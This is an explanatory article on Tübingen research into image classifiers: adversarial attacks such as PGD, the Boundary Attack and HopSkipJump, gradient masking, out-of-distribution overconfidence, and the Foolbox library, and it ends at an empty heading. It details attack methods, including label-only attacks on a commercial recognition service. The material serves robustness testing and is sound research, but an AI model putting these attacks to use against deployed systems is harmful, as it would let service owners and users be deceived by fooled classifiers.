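# Tübingen research on testing adversarial robustness and on overconfidence outside the training data

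## Two ways an image classifier can mislead: small changes and unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. Developers usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of correct answers on test images held back from training. A classifier with high accuracy can still mislead in two ways. Its answer may change when someone alters a correctly classified image by an amount too small for a person to notice. It may also assign a probability near 100% to one of its classes when the image belongs to none of them.

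Since about 2017, research groups in Tübingen have worked on both problems, with much of their work focused on measurement. A classifier can appear robust simply because a test searches badly for harmful changes and finds few of them. For unfamiliar inputs, a test that averages over harmless images can miss the ones on which the classifier is certain and wrong. The Tübingen groups developed stronger tests. They also proved that ordinary networks fail on unfamiliar inputs and that networks they redesigned have bounded confidence on them.

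### From logits to confidence

For each of its K classes, a classifier computes one raw score, the logit. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. If the classes cat, dog and ship have logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The prediction is "cat", with a confidence of 66.5%. Adding the same number to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, but multiplying the logits by 3 raises the confidence to 95.0%, and multiplying them by 10 raises it to 99.995%. The prediction is still "cat" in each case.

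Confidence therefore depends on the scale of the logits, and nothing in the formula ties that scale to the chance of being right. Training tends to increase the scale because the usual loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, and it keeps falling as $p_y$ approaches 1. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network they had trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence on the noise was 91%.

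Most of the experiments in this field use five public datasets:

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100: the same format and size as CIFAR-10, but with 100 classes.
- SVHN: colour crops of house numbers from street-level photographs, with the ten digits as classes.
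- ImageNet: larger photographs, in the usual version over a million of them in 1,000 classes.

### Adversarial examples and how to find them

Let x be an image that the classifier labels correctly. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid image z that lies within a distance ε of x but that the classifier assigns to a different class. The threat model is the set of images the attacker may choose from, and any statement about robustness is relative to a threat model.

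The l-infinity distance, one of the two most used in the literature, is the largest difference between two images in any single pixel value. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to the range from 0 to 1. The usual limit for CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255, lets the attacker change each value by up to eight of the original steps, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere between 112 and 128. The attacker may change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32 pixels in three colours) at once.

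The l2 distance is the ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker can change a single value by half its range, or change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps out of 255 each. A classifier that withstands one kind of change may not withstand the other.

The number of allowed images is far too large to try them all, so an attacker needs a direction. A white-box attack, one with full access to the network, takes it from the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step under the l-infinity distance as

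$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, α the step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ the projection onto the allowed set. The attack computes the gradient, keeps only its signs, moves every pixel value up or down by α, and pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues α was 2 and ε was 8 on the 0–255 scale, so a value that moves the same way each time reaches the limit at the fourth step. The attack often starts from a random point in the allowed set, and an attacker can repeat it from many. An older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one single step of size ε.

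The same procedure also serves as a defence. In adversarial training, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and then updates the weights on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues describe this as an approximate solution of

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

in which the inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum the developer's. It costs accuracy on ordinary images. Their CIFAR-10 architecture reached 95.2% with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training.

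### Why a failed attack proves little

Researchers report the result of an attack as robust accuracy: the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which the attack found no adversarial example. That number depends on the attack as well as on the classifier. Here is what Mądry and colleagues measured on one and the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Accuracy |
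|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

This table counts an image as robust if one particular search found no adversarial example for it. A better search might find one, so every robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true figure, the share of images with no adversarial example anywhere in the allowed set. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, on the defence of Mądry and colleagues, they measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, known as a certificate, that no allowed change causes a misclassification.

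Three percentage points are a tolerable error. The errors become enormous under gradient masking, where a model's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist. The cat, dog and ship classifier shows how little this takes. Multiply its logits by 1,000, to 2000, 1000 and 0. In computer arithmetic the probability of "cat" is now exactly 1 and the other two are exactly 0. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

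$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

and every factor in front of a gradient is zero. PGD computes a step of length zero and stays where it is. The decisions are the same as before on every possible image, so the classifier is exactly as fragile as it was, but the attack fails and the measured robustness is close to the ordinary accuracy.

Croce and Hein found that a published CIFAR-10 defence was much less robust than a single attack suggested. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered images and fell only to 79.67% under a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, which would have made it by far the most robust model of its time. The full ensemble of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD far more effective against it.

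Defences of the period often produced the same effect in other ways. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) sorted these defences by cause and described a way around each. Some defences passed the image through a processing step with no usable derivative, so they replaced that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If a defence randomised the input or the network, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. If a defence ran a long loop of computation in which gradients vanished or exploded, they rewrote the problem in other variables.

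They also listed warning signs that a robustness figure may be unreliable. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack with access to the gradients should do at least as well as a black-box attack, which uses only the model's outputs. With no limit on how much it can change an image, a working attack should succeed on every image. If results break one of these rules, the attack is probably flawed.

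Researchers wanted better tests because published defences kept failing. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten schemes for recognising adversarial examples and defeated all ten. A year later, Athalye and colleagues tested the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, each within the threat model its inventors had chosen. Four of the seven, tested without added adversarial training, fell to 0% accuracy. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, held at 47%.

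The inventors of these defences had tested them and reported high robustness, apparently in good faith. The problem, as Athalye and colleagues point out, is that one successful attack refutes a defence, while its inventor has to show that no attack can succeed. Inventors also have little incentive to tune an attack well against their own model. A fixed, strong attack that anyone can run makes the test depend less on the inventor's judgement.

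### Inputs from outside the task

A classifier for ten kinds of object can only choose among those ten. Its probabilities sum to 1 for any input, even an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which has nothing to do with the task. In-distribution inputs are the kind its developers trained it to classify. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a network on CIFAR-10 and gave it house numbers from SVHN. Its average confidence was 80.0% on the house numbers, compared with 94.9% on CIFAR-10's own test images. They also proved that, for the most common type of network, confidence approaches 100% far from the training data in almost every direction.

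The gap between 80.0% and 94.9% is still somewhat useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple detector based on it that accepts an input if the confidence exceeds a threshold and flags it otherwise. A high threshold flags many legitimate images and a low one accepts many unfamiliar ones, so researchers compare detectors with two measures that do not depend on the choice of threshold.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. The other measure, for which lower is better, is the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, or FPR at 95% TPR. It is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs.

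A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept half of the OOD images. Suppose it scores twenty in-distribution images, eighteen of them at 0.99, one at 0.80 and one at 0.50, and four OOD images at 0.95, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30. The eighteen images at 0.99 outrank all four OOD images, giving 72 of the 80 pairs. The image at 0.80 outranks two OOD images and the image at 0.50 outranks one, so the AUROC is 75/80, or about 94%. To accept nineteen of the twenty in-distribution images, the detector needs a threshold of 0.80, which also admits two of the four OOD images, so the FPR is 50%.

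For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the normally trained network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 85.0% but an FPR of 78.3%. The results also depend heavily on the detection method. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) cut the FPR on one pair of datasets from 34.7% to 4.3% by rescaling the logits and slightly altering the input before scoring it. Both measures remain in use, for instance in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026).

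Average confidence and AUROC are both averages over the out-of-distribution (OOD) images the tester picked. Hein and colleagues started from noise images, on which their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 82.5%, and used projected gradient descent (PGD) to search for similar noise images that raised its confidence. The average confidence rose to 100%, and the AUROC fell from 82.7% to 3.5%, far below the 50% expected by chance, because the network was more confident about the new noise images than about nearly all real photographs.

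In 2018, Hein and colleagues still described adversarial examples as a problem related to, but different from, overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. The German Research Foundation's entry for *Towards everywhere reliable classification*, a project Hein has led since 2021, calls the separation of the two problems "artificial".

### The research groups

Matthias Hein's group at the University of Tübingen did most of the work on AutoAttack, confidence and explanations, with Francesco Croce, Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke, Maximilian Augustin, Valentyn Boreiko and Maximilian Müller. Jonas Rauber developed the attack library Foolbox in Matthias Bethge's computational neuroscience and machine learning lab, also at Tübingen. Wieland Brendel joined Bethge's lab as a postdoctoral researcher and, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, started a robust machine learning group in 2020. Roland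 Zimmermann did a doctorate with Brendel. The main outside partners were Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. EPFL (2025) lists Hein and Flammarion as Andriushchenko's advisors and credits Andriushchenko's thesis with creating RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

Several of these people now work on the safety of advanced AI systems. Meinke is head of research at Apollo Research, which studies scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems, according to its page *About Apollo*. Zimmermann works on deceptive alignment in Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team, according to *Roland Zimmermann*, a profile from the research training programme MATS. Andriushchenko joined the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen in September 2025 to build a group for AI safety and alignment. Others stayed closer to general machine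 learning. Croce is an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland and Augustin works for the AI company Mistral, according to the University of Tübingen's page *Prof. Dr. Matthias Hein*.

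## The Boundary Attack: finding adversarial examples from the predicted label alone

Gradient masking defeats attacks that rely on gradients, so one remedy is to attack without them. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted the existing attacks by what the attacker needs to know, and found simple defences against score-based and transfer attacks too. Score-based attacks need the class probabilities or logits (Square Attack is a later example). Many of them use these numbers to estimate gradients, and random elements in the network can spoil the estimates. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute network and finds adversarial examples for it, hoping they also fool the target, but a defender can train on such examples in advance.

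Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack was the first of them to work on deep networks for ImageNet-sized photographs. Its inventors released it in Foolbox, their library of attacks.

### A random walk along the boundary

PGD starts at the original image and searches outwards. The Boundary Attack starts from an image that already has a different label, however far away, and works inwards. In an untargeted attack, where any wrong class will do, the starting image is random noise, which the attack redraws until its label differs from the original's. In a targeted attack, where the attacker wants one particular class, it is a real image of that class. Each round then has four steps:

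1. Draw Gaussian noise for every pixel value and rescale it to length δ·d, where d is the current l2 distance to the original.
2. Project the result onto the sphere of radius d around the original, so that the image has moved sideways and is no nearer than before.
3. Move towards the original by ε·d.
4. Query the classifier. If the label is still wrong, keep the new image, and otherwise go back to the previous one.

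In an example with only two pixels, each altered image is a point whose coordinates are the changes to the first and second pixels, so the original image of a dog lies at (0, 0). If the classifier outputs "cat" whenever the first pixel has risen by 3 or more, the boundary is a vertical line, and the nearest adversarial example is (3, 0), at distance 3.

The attack starts at (6, 8), at distance 10, and moves straight inwards to (3, 4), at distance 5. It can't go further inwards from there, because it would cross the line and the label would return to "dog". Instead, it tries sideways steps along the circle of radius 5. A step in one direction crosses the line, so the attack discards it. A step in the other direction leads to (4, 3), which is still labelled "cat" and still at distance 5. From there the attack can move inwards to (3, 2.25), at distance 3.75. Another step sideways to (3.6, 1.05)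 and then inwards to (3, 0.875) reduces the distance to 3.125. Real steps are much smaller, and a photograph has far more than two sideways directions.

The attack sets both step sizes itself. At a straight boundary, about half the small sideways steps should keep the wrong label, so the attack also queries the classifier after step 2 and tracks the success rate. If the rate is much lower than 50%, the boundary bends too much over the length of a step, and the attack reduces δ. If it is near 50% or higher, the attack increases δ. It adjusts ε in the same way, based on how often the inward move succeeds. Near the end almost no inward move succeeds, and the attack has converged when ε approaches zero. It may stop at a local minimum. Ten runs on one image ended in two different solutions at similar distances.

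### Perturbation sizes and query counts

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with FGSM, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which all use gradients. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear classifier and steps towards the nearest class boundary. The Carlini–Wagner attack is a longer and more refined gradient search. The table gives the median squared change per pixel value, in millionths, for untargeted attacks on 1,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 250 from ImageNet. Smaller changes are better for the attacker.

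| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.075 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.22 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.10 |

The Boundary Attack had the best result on CIFAR-10 and the second best on the other two datasets, although it used only the predicted labels. In targeted attacks, it came second to Carlini–Wagner on all three datasets. The gap was small on CIFAR-10 (33 against 30) and larger on an ImageNet network (9.9 against 5.7).

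With pixel values between 0 and 1, the Boundary Attack's results correspond to a typical change of 0.6 steps on the 0-to-255 scale for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 steps for ImageNet. Saving an ImageNet photograph altered this little in the usual whole-number format would round most of the change away. The ImageNet figures are therefore better read as measurements of how close the boundary lies than as a description of a practical threat.

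The Boundary Attack needs far more queries than attacks that use gradients. To attack ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet network, DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations per image, and Carlini–Wagner needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million predictions. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) reports that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, attacking a single image would take about eleven hours.

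The attack used these 1.2 million queries to converge fully, but the change becomes hard to see much earlier. In one targeted example, the attack started from a photograph of a dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, while the network still classified the image as a dalmatian.

### Why masked gradients do not stop it

Multiplying the logits by 1,000, which stalled PGD in the earlier example, does not change the predicted labels. With the same random numbers, the Boundary Attack would therefore take the same steps against both versions of the classifier and end at the same adversarial example.

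Defensive distillation, a well-known defence of the time, had this weakness. The developer trains a network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, and then trains a second network of the same design on the first one's output probabilities, using the same division. At test time the developer removes the division, which makes the logits T times larger and masks the gradients in the same way. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but the rate recovered once attackers computed gradients from the logits instead of the output probabilities.

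Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack unmodified on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where FGSM failed. On MNIST, the attack's median squared change rose from 3,600 millionths on standard networks to 4,200 on distilled ones. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 5.6 to 13 millionths. They concluded that distillation does not significantly increase robustness. The CIFAR-10 distance, which is the square root of the squared change, grew by half, but only from 0.6 to 0.9 steps on the 255-step pixel scale.

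An attack that needs only labels can also be used on models whose owners reveal nothing else. Clarifai, which sells image recognition over the internet, offered one model that recognized more than 500 brands and another that recognized more than 10,000 celebrities. Brendel and colleagues gave the attack only the top name each model returned, and found altered images on which the models named a different brand or person, or none. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. For a few images the change was as small as on those networks, but for most the squared change was between 1,000 and 10,000 millionths, or roughly 8 to 25 steps out of 255, and some images had slightly visible noise. The researchers tested several hand-picked images and reported no success rate, so their results show that such attacks were possible on a commercial service but not how often they would work.

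### The Brendel–Bethge attack: the same boundary with gradients

When the tester has the network, most of those queries are unnecessary. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) kept the Boundary Attack's route but computed the steps instead of choosing them at random. Their attack, now usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack, also starts far from the original, at a real image with a different label. It then finds the boundary with a binary search of at most ten steps along the line from that image to the original.

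The boundary consists of the points where the correct class and its strongest rival have equal log-probabilities. The gradient of the difference between the two is perpendicular to it. At (3, 4) in the two-pixel example, one gradient reveals that the boundary is vertical. If steps may be up to 2 long, the attack goes straight down the line to (3, 2) and then to (3, 0). In general, each step δ solves

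$$\min_{\delta}\ \|x-\tilde{x}-\delta\|_p \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0\le \tilde{x}+\delta\le 1,\quad b^{\top}\delta=c,\quad \|\delta\|_2^2\le r$$

where x is the original, x̃ the current image and b the gradient. The first condition keeps the pixel values valid. The second puts the new image on the boundary as far as a flat approximation allows, with c correcting for any current distance from it. The third limits the step to a region where that approximation is trustworthy, and its limit r is the only setting to choose. The distance can be l2, l-infinity, l1 (the sum of all changes) or l0 (the number of changed values).

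Gradients are also more reliable at the boundary than near the original input. At the boundary, the correct class and the competing class have equal probability, so neither probability can saturate at 1, however large the logits.

The new attack's advantage depended on the network. On an adversarially trained MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues, it found adversarial examples at a median l2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. Under an l-infinity limit of 0.33, the same network had 60.1% accuracy against PGD and 49.1% against the new attack. On their CIFAR-10 network, the two attacks were practically equal, at 57.1% and 57.0%. Brendel and colleagues had tuned the rival attacks extensively, so poor settings probably don't explain the MNIST gap.

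The l2 version came close to its final result after 10 to 20 queries, while Carlini–Wagner often took several hundred iterations. But the attack needs a usable gradient, so it can't be used on a service that returns only labels, and a defence with a non-differentiable component can still block it.

### Fewer queries from labels alone

The Boundary Attack wastes information. When a step fails, it discards the image and learns nothing about where the boundary lies. *HopSkipJumpAttack* puts those failures to use. From a point x on the boundary, it sends out B small random nudges u, each of length δ, and computes

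$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where φ is +1 if the nudged image still has a wrong label and −1 if it doesn't. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the adversarial region, so labels alone yield an estimate of the gradient's direction. At (3, 4) in the two-pixel example, nudges to the right count positively and nudges to the left negatively, and the estimate points right. The attack takes a long first step, equal to the current distance of 5, to (8, 4). A binary search towards the original then ends at (3, 1.5), at distance 3.35. B is 100 in the first round and grows with the square root of the round number.

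Chen and colleagues measured these median l2 distances on two ResNet networks:

| Setting | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
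| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump also has a version for the l-infinity distance, on which the Boundary Attack performed badly. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, HopSkipJump succeeded on 11.0% of images with 50,000 queries, while an iterative gradient attack with full access to the network succeeded on 7.4%. Athalye and colleagues list it as a warning sign when an attack with less access does better than one with full access. Here it means that the gradient attack's result overstated the network's robustness.

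Brendel and colleagues had hoped in 2017 that label-only attacks would also cope with random elements in a classifier. In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) replaced 5% of an MNIST classifier's answers with random wrong labels. HopSkipJump's median perturbation rose from 0.006 to 0.022, because a single wrong answer can send the binary search to the wrong place. Their own version estimates the noise level and adds queries where it needs them, and its median perturbation stayed at 0.006 even with 10% wrong answers. Randomness therefore means that a label-only attack needs more queries, but it doesn't make the classifier much more robust.

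Many later attacks build on one of these two designs. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides the field into random search, as in the Boundary Attack, and methods that estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, as in HopSkipJump. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, added momentum, so each step also uses earlier ones. With 10,000 queries per ImageNet image, their attack reached a mean l2 distance of 3.92 on Inception-v4, an older network, and 3.99 on the newer Swin Transformer. HopSkipJump reached 11.65 and 10.64. QEBA, an attack from 2020, was slightly better than theirs on the older network (3.66) but worse on the newer one (7.02). Using two similar networks whose gradients the attacker can compute lowered their attack's distances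 to 3.05 and 3.23.

The number of queries falls much further if the attacker only has to stay within a fixed l-infinity limit. RayS, also from 2020, moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and searches only over the signs, flipping them in blocks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts such a search from a pattern based on the image's frequencies. With a limit of 0.05, about 13 on the 0–255 pixel scale, and at most 5,000 queries, its attack fooled a ResNet-50 on all 200 test images, with a median of 39 queries. RayS also fooled it on all 200, with a median of 263.

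Their comparison with HopSkipJump is less convincing. They report that the attack succeeded on 21% of images. But Chen and colleagues had tested it on a ResNet-50 with the same number of queries and measured a median l-infinity distance of 0.017, which implies success on more than half.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity Approximations* (2026) nevertheless describes decision-based attacks as often needing up to tens of thousands of queries. Both figures can be right because the number of queries depends on the goal. A few dozen can be enough to cause some wrong label when large changes to the input are allowed, while finding a near-minimal change or forcing a chosen class takes thousands or more. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) proved a lower bound on the queries an attacker needs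 to match one with full access to the model. The bound depends on the entropy of the classifier's decision boundaries, which is roughly how uncertain the attacker is about their position.

Targeted attacks remain hard, especially on robust networks. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts from several varied images derived from an example of the target class. With 5,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 0.03, it succeeded on 81.0% of images for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and 5.7% for an adversarially trained one. Masked gradients can't explain that difference, because the attack doesn't use gradients.

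## Foolbox and other attack libraries: making robustness tests repeatable

Researchers need code for a published attack before they can test a network with it, and until about 2017 they often wrote that code anew for each paper. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) reported in *Foolbox* that most attacks had either no public code or code for only one deep-learning framework, the software researchers use to build and train networks. They also found that when several versions of an attack existed, the versions often differed in so many details that nobody could compare their results directly.

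Mistakes in attack code usually make a network look more robust than it is, because a faulty attack finds fewer adversarial examples. One common mistake is setting ε for the wrong input range. Some networks expect pixel values between 0 and 1, and others expect values between 0 and 255. An ε of 0.03 allows a change of about 8 steps out of 255 on the first scale, but only 0.03 of a step on the second, which is almost never enough for an attack to succeed.

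Results are also hard to compare when an attack's settings go unreported. Running PGD for more steps lowered the measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, so a reader who knows only that someone ran PGD can't tell which accuracy figure to compare with.

### The parts of Foolbox

Foolbox is a free Python library that splits an attack into four parts, each of which a tester can exchange without touching the others:

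- The model wrapper gives every attack the same functions for computing predictions and gradients. The first version supported six frameworks. It could also combine the predictions of one network with the gradients of another, which lets a gradient attack work on a network that has no usable gradients of its own.
- The criterion defines success. It can be any wrong class, one particular class, the absence of the original class from the top k predictions, or a class probability that crosses a threshold.
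- The distance measures the size of the change. Foolbox expressed every change as a fraction of the allowed input range, so results on the two pixel scales were comparable.
- The attack searches for the altered image. The first version had more than 15, including FGSM, DeepFool and, later, the Boundary Attack.

Rauber and colleagues also said that testers should report the Foolbox version, the input images, the attacks, any non-default settings, the criterion and the distance measure. The version matters because a change to an attack can change a result. They reserved the last digit of a version number such as 2.1.3 for fixes that don't affect results, so robustness figures from versions with the same first two digits should be comparable.

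Later releases did not always follow this rule. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, version 3.3.3 fixed the AdamPGD attack, which had not been using Adam, the optimization method it is named after. Such a fix can change results even though only the last digit of the version number changes, so it is safer to report the full number.

### From smallest changes to a curve

Foolbox originally searched for the smallest change that fools the network on each image. Its version of FGSM, for example, computed the gradient once and then looked for the smallest step size that changed the label. Rauber and colleagues defined a network's robustness as the average of these smallest distances:

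$$R = \langle \rho(x)\rangle_x,\qquad \rho(x)=\min_{\delta}\, d(x,x+\delta)\ \text{ such that } x+\delta \text{ is adversarial}$$

The distances also give the robust accuracy at every ε, while a test at a single ε gives it only for that value. Suppose a network misclassifies one of five test images from the start, so that image's distance is 0, and an attack needs changes of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06 for the others. Robust accuracy is then 80% at ε = 0, 60% at 0.01, 20% at 0.03 and 0% from 0.06 onwards.

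Nobody can compute the smallest change to an image that will fool a realistic network, so every distance an attack finds is an upper bound on that minimum. Rauber and colleagues therefore recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest distance for each image. If a second attack fools the network on the last image with a change of 0.03, robust accuracy at ε = 0.03 falls from 20% to zero, even if the second attack is worse on all the other images.

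### The 2020 rewrite

The first two versions of Foolbox exchanged data with each framework through NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. Networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), but NumPy runs on the computer's main processor, so data had to move back and forth between the two. Many of the attack's own calculations also ran on the main processor, which was slower.

Writing each attack directly in a framework's own commands would have required a separate copy for every framework. PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two dominant ones, use different names even for adding up numbers, and quite different commands for computing gradients. Rauber, Bethge and Brendel (2020) solved this in *EagerPy* with a translation layer. EagerPy wraps the framework's own array in a thin object and passes each operation on to the framework, so the data stay on the GPU. An attack written once in EagerPy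 runs in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, a newer framework from Google.

Gradients were the hardest part to unify. In JAX, a programmer writes the loss as a function and asks for its derivative, and EagerPy reproduces this approach in the other two frameworks. Automated tests check that the frameworks give consistent results.

Foolbox 3, also called Foolbox Native, is a complete rewrite of the library, built on EagerPy. It attacks a whole batch of images at once, which suits a GPU much better than attacking them one by one. The library's page on the Python package index, PyPI's *Foolbox*, describes it as "much faster" than versions 1 and 2.

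In return, the prototype, *foolbox-native*, dropped the old Foolbox's guarantee that every returned image was adversarial, so users had to check this themselves. The finished version 3 takes a list of ε values and reports, for each image and each value, whether the attack succeeded.

### One evaluation, step by step

In the current version, the core of an evaluation takes four lines:

```python
wrapped = foolbox.PyTorchModel(network, bounds=(0, 1), preprocessing=norm)
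attack = foolbox.attacks.LinfPGD()
_, altered, success = attack(wrapped, photos, labels, epsilons=[0.0, 0.01, 0.03, 1.0])
robust_accuracy = 1 - success.float().mean(dim=-1)
```

The first line wraps the network, declares that its pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and specifies the preprocessing. A standard ImageNet network expects each colour value to have an average subtracted and then to be divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. The wrapper does this after the attack has changed the image, so ε refers to actual pixel values. If the tester standardized the images first and then allowed a change of 0.03, the real limit would be only about 0.007, or less than 2 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

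Before attacking, the tester should measure accuracy on unmodified images, because an unexpectedly low figure suggests wrong preprocessing or labels. In the worked example for *foolbox-native*, a ResNet-18 classified 15 of 16 ImageNet photographs correctly, or 93.75%. An iterative attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.03 and steps of 0.005 reduced this to 0%, as did an l2 attack with a limit of 2.0. Sixteen images are enough to show that an ordinary network has no robustness at these limits, but too few to compare two robust networks, since each image changes the accuracy by 6.25 percentage points.

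The last ε in the list, 1.0, checks that the attack works. At that limit the attacker can turn any photograph into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero. Even at 0.5, the attacker can turn every photograph into the same uniform grey image. The network gives that image one label, so only photographs of that class could still be classified correctly. If the measured accuracy is higher than this at either ε, the attack is failing.

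The same example for a TensorFlow network with inputs from 0 to 255 multiplies ε and the step size by 255. After the rewrite, users thus have to do the conversion that the old distance measures did for them. Since version 3.3.3, Foolbox checks that the images lie within the declared range, which catches images on the wrong scale but not a wrongly scaled ε.

### Other libraries and their upkeep

Rauber and colleagues presented Foolbox as an improvement on the older CleverHans, supporting more frameworks and offering more ways to define a successful attack. Foolbox concentrates on attacks, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also includes defences, evaluation metrics and certification methods. In an undated overview, Wenink counted 41 attacks in Foolbox and ranked it second in size, after ART.

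Torchattacks works only with PyTorch and needs very little code. *adversarial-attacks-pytorch*, a page that compares Torchattacks with other libraries, includes a sample call that runs PGD with a perturbation limit of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and four steps. With so few steps, the call is a quick demonstration but a weak test. The page also lists frequent updates among ART's advantages, but it is undated, so it doesn't show how active ART is in 2026.

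Foolbox is still available but hardly changes. PyUp dates its latest release, 3.3.4, to 4 March 2024, and PyPI lists no newer version. The developers say they test it with PyTorch 1.10.1, which was released in 2021. Ecosyste.ms' *Foolbox Native* shows no recorded code changes in the year to about late 2025, and OpenTrain dates the last code upload to around the beginning of December 2025. People still use Foolbox, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 13,827 downloads in one month of 2026.

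### AttackBench: ranking the implementations

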